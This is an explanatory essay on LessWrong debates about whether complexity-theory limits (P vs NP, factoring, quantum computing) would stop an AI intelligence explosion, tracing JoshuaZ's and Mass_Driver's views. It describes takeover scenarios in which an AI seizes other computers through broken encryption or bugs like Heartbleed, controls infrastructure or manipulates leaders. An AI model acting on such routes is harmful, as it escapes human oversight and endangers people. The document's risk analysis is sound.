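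## Why did JoshuaZ still take AI risk seriously, and did the view change?

JoshuaZ gave no figure to compare with Yudkowsky's or the Metaculus forecast, but did explain why doubts about FOOM were no reason to relax. Most of the explanation is in the long comment under *What To Do*, which describes several ways the complexity argument might fail. The comments under *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion* add a warning about JoshuaZ's motives.

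### Limits that nobody has proved

In the second of those threads, a reader who had also been arguing against an intelligence explosion called JoshuaZ "far more knowledgeable than me". JoshuaZ didn't accept the compliment, and pointed out that almost all the major boundaries in the argument were conjectural and that an intelligence explosion might be "quite easy" if P equalled NP in a practical way.

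The argument depends on P, NP, PSPACE and EXP being far apart. Each class contains the one before it. Computer scientists have proved that P and EXP differ, so at least one class must be larger than the one before it, but they haven't proved which. No one has ruled out that P equals PSPACE. If it does, circuit design and memory management have polynomial-time methods, though these might still be too slow to use.

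JoshuaZ also agreed strongly with Shulman that people had found good algorithms for many problems that once looked intractable, and that P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, had turned out to be large. JoshuaZ guessed that most people in the early 1970s would have said no polynomial-time method could test whether a number is prime, but three computer scientists in India found one in 2002. JoshuaZ added that programmers had made some practical software much faster without moving the underlying problem into an easier complexity class.

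The surprise about primes is only weak evidence that P might equal NP, because nobody had shown that testing for primes was NP-complete. Computer scientists have identified thousands of NP-complete problems and have not found a fast method for any of them. The remark about faster software matters more, because a program that runs a thousand times faster is just as useful to an AI whether or not the problem it solves has been shown to belong to an easier complexity class.

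### Breaking codes without P = NP

JoshuaZ pointed out that no known encryption system rests on an NP-complete problem, so P could differ from NP in a strong sense and essentially all encryption could still be breakable. This matters because in many FOOM stories the AI takes over large numbers of other people's computers.

Factoring shows why the two questions can have different answers. Suppose we want to know whether a large number has a prime factor below 1,000. A full list of its prime factors proves the answer either way, because anyone can check that the factors are prime, multiply them together and look for a small one. So "no" answers are as quick to check as "yes" answers. If a problem like this were NP-complete, every problem in NP would have quickly checkable "no" answers, which most complexity theorists doubt. Factoring is therefore probably easier than the NP-complete problems,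 but nobody knows how much easier.

JoshuaZ's statement needs a small qualification, because some code designers have started from NP-complete problems. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a code based on the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total. Adi Shamir broke it a few years later by exploiting the lists' hidden structure, which allowed the intended reader to decode the message. This is an example of cousin_it's objection that easy cases work in an attacker's favour.

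An AI might not need any new mathematics to get into a computer. JoshuaZ noted that it could find security flaws in how people had built a system, even if the encryption itself was sound. A well-known example is the Heartbleed bug, disclosed in 2014 in a widely used encryption library. It let an outsider ask a server for a few bytes and receive up to 64 kilobytes of its memory, sometimes including the secret keys. An attacker with the keys could read the messages even though the encryption was as strong as before.

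Flaws like this are JoshuaZ's most practical reason for concern, because they give an AI a way to take over other people's computers regardless of what is true in complexity theory.

### Quantum computers

JoshuaZ thought a quantum computer might let an AI avoid almost all of these limits. BQP is the class of problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Nobody has proved that BQP lies inside NP, so quantum computers might solve problems whose answers an ordinary computer can't check quickly. JoshuaZ also thought it plausible that some quantum algorithm solves NP-complete problems in close to polynomial time, even if no ordinary algorithm does. An AI with such a machine might go FOOM mainly by improving its software. JoshuaZ concluded that if practical quantum computers arrived, running an AI on one would be "a bad idea".

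The known quantum algorithms are less alarming for NP-complete problems. The best general quantum method for searching N possibilities takes about √N steps, and computer scientists have proved that no quantum method can do substantially better without exploiting the problem's structure. A logical formula with 100 true-or-false variables has about 10^30 possible combinations. An ordinary computer testing a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all, while a quantum computer taking a billion steps a second would need about 13 days. With 200 variables, the quantum computer would also need about 40 trillion years.

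A general quantum search makes larger problems manageable, but its running time still grows exponentially. JoshuaZ worried instead about an algorithm that exploits a problem's structure, as Peter Shor's 1994 quantum method for factoring does. Most specialists doubt that such an algorithm exists for NP-complete problems, but they can't rule it out.

JoshuaZ also mentioned a stranger possibility that Scott Aaronson had discussed, using miniature wormholes to help with computation, which would make everything in PSPACE easy. JoshuaZ didn't think this added much to the danger, because an AI able to build such wormholes would already have gone FOOM or be very close to it.

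JoshuaZ ends the long comment by looking forward to sleeping better once someone proves that P differs from NP. By JoshuaZ's own account, the proof should help only a little, because it would not resolve the concerns about factoring, software bugs and quantum computers.

### Bias and the case for more research

JoshuaZ twice raised the possibility of bias. In the *What To Do* thread, JoshuaZ wondered whether the argument came from wanting "something near my field" to feel useful. In the other 2011 thread, JoshuaZ called this a "major danger" and described it as motivated cognition, or reasoning towards a conclusion one wants to be true.

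A bias of this kind suggests where to look for a mistake in the argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Someone who works near complexity theory knows many problems that are hard in general, and can easily overestimate how often an engineer runs into the hard cases. cousin_it had found a weakness in the argument on this point.

JoshuaZ thought the argument meant that more research was needed, "not that it is a slamdunk against runaway self-improvement", since some limits might be close and others far away. The other participant in that exchange thought the limits on technological progress were far off, and suggested that the lack of results might mean they were hard to find. The data-compression researcher Matt Mahoney had done some work on limits to self-improvement, but neither participant was impressed by it, and JoshuaZ called the models "simplistic and weak".

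This is a more cautious position than the thread's title suggests. One reader congratulated XiXiDu on apparently being "the first in our tribe to dissent", although JoshuaZ had been raising complexity since at least November 2010. The same reader noticed that XiXiDu's complaint was about how the risk ranked against others, and proposed a title with the words "Low-Priority Global Risk". JoshuaZ's argument was about how fast an AI could improve itself, and did not directly address ranking.

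The ranking depends on how many people already work on each problem, as well as on the probability of disaster. *What To Do* quotes Eric Jordan, a reader of Baez's blog, on Yudkowsky's argument that Baez would make more difference in a less crowded field, because millions of bright people were already working for the environment. As an invented example, suppose an AI disaster is 20 times less likely than an equally bad environmental one, but has 10,000 times fewer people working to prevent it. If one person's effect shrinks in proportion to the number of people working on a problem, and the two problems are otherwise equally easy to work on, an extra person does 500 times more good working on AI. Someone could therefore accept everything JoshuaZ said about complexity and still choose to work on AI risk.

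### Mass_Driver and the AI that stops early

Another LessWrong writer, Mass_Driver, considered what would happen if the limits were real. In *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?* (2010), Mass_Driver listed three ways an AI might fail to go FOOM in the next century or so:

- **Human failure:** people destroy themselves, or some other disaster does, before anyone builds an AI capable of it.
- **Hardware failure:** physics stops computers from getting much better, and the computing power a self-improving AI needs stays unaffordable.
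- **Software failure:** an AI understands its own code perfectly well, but no better version of that code exists.

Mass_Driver credited JoshuaZ with "some help" on this list but did not say which parts. The software failure is closest to JoshuaZ's argument, though Mass_Driver described it in terms of information theory and did not mention P or NP.

The rest of the essay is best read as Mass_Driver's own view. Mass_Driver thought Yudkowsky had made several good arguments that AI would probably go FOOM, and wanted only to prepare for the chance that it wouldn't.

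To show that a limited AI could still be dangerous, Mass_Driver imagined a supercomputer running at 10^20 operations a second. Yudkowsky had proposed that a friendly AI should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. Mass_Driver supposed that working this out would take 10^36 operations a second. An AI that improved itself until it hit a hard limit at 10^25 would be 100 billion times too slow to do this, but it might still be able to take over cars, satellites and factories, or manipulate political leaders.

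Mass_Driver admitted that the numbers were probably off by many orders of magnitude. The starting figure was roughly 40,000 times too high, since the fastest supercomputer of late 2010 managed about 2.6 × 10^15 calculations a second. Operations per second are also an odd measure of self-improvement, because better software gets more out of each operation without making the chips run faster. These problems matter little to the argument, which requires only that an AI become able to dominate society before it stops improving.

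Mass_Driver noted that the main operating systems of the day could not keep out even casual human troublemakers, which is close to JoshuaZ's point about security flaws. This suggests, though it doesn't show, that an AI may not need to be very far beyond us to do enormous damage.

The essay is less convincing about rivals. Mass_Driver expected the leading AI to keep extending its lead, because the more computers and factories it controlled, the faster it would grow. But this argument holds only while the leader is still growing. If it hits a limit before it has taken over, a rival six months behind could reach the same limit six months later. A low enough limit would make it harder for one AI to dominate the rest, although several powerful AIs could still be a disaster for people.

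Mass_Driver also proposed a stopgap, a "shield AI" that would keep the world roughly as it was and destroy any AI that grew too powerful too quickly. Hard limits on self-improvement could make an early mistake with this plan permanent. If the shield AI were already close to the maximum power an AI can have, people might never be able to build anything powerful enough to remove it, even after they had worked out how to make a friendly AI.

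### What changed between 2010 and 2015

JoshuaZ's known statements about FOOM and AI risk fall mostly within about a year, with one much later addition.

| Date | Position |
|---|---|
| November 2010 | Most of the probability of a FOOM lies in practical P = NP. A later edit accepts that the barrier may be much smaller if P differs from NP. |
| Probably April 2011 | A strong form of P ≠ NP makes a FOOM much less likely, but not impossible. An AI on an ordinary computer would need better hardware as well as better software. |
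| 2011, under *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion* | Quick diminishing returns are plausible, but the limits are conjectural and need more research. |
| 2011, under *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* | Limits on algorithms matter mainly to an AI that improves only its software. |
| 2015 | AI is unlikely to be the Great Filter, but may still be a danger to us. |

The 2010 edit is the only clear change of mind about FOOM, and it lasted. In the long 2011 comment, JoshuaZ credited cousin_it with the point that real problems have regularities, and added that regularities in chip design might make hardware easier to improve than JoshuaZ's argument assumed. This concession seems to have made JoshuaZ less confident in the barrier, but JoshuaZ still thought strong limits would make a FOOM much less likely.

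Other differences are probably changes of emphasis. In 2010, JoshuaZ was arguing with rwallace, who thought the universe had no room left for a FOOM, and JoshuaZ stressed how much an undiscovered algorithm could do. In April 2011, JoshuaZ was arguing with Shulman and Tyler, who took large gains from software seriously, and stressed how many routines could be improved only a little.

JoshuaZ described factoring as a possible route to great power in 2010 and as a possible dead end for research in April 2011. These claims are compatible, because nobody knows whether a much faster factoring method for ordinary computers exists. In the other 2011 thread, JoshuaZ returned to the more worrying possibility, saying that an AI with a better factoring method could do a lot with even minimal internet access.

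The comment under *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* is harder to classify because it leaves out the April warning that chip design involves hard computational problems of its own. JoshuaZ may have softened the view, or may just have kept the reply to Vladimir_Nesov short.

The 2015 post doesn't show whether the view changed, because its argument about visible AIs applies equally to a takeoff lasting a week or a century. JoshuaZ doesn't seem to have returned to the complexity argument between 2012 and 2014, or after 2015, though comments are easy to miss on a forum as large as LessWrong. JoshuaZ has also made no known statement about whether the later success of deep learning made a FOOM seem more or less likely. This silence is poor evidence that the view stayed the same, since a single conversation with cousin_it changed it in 2010.
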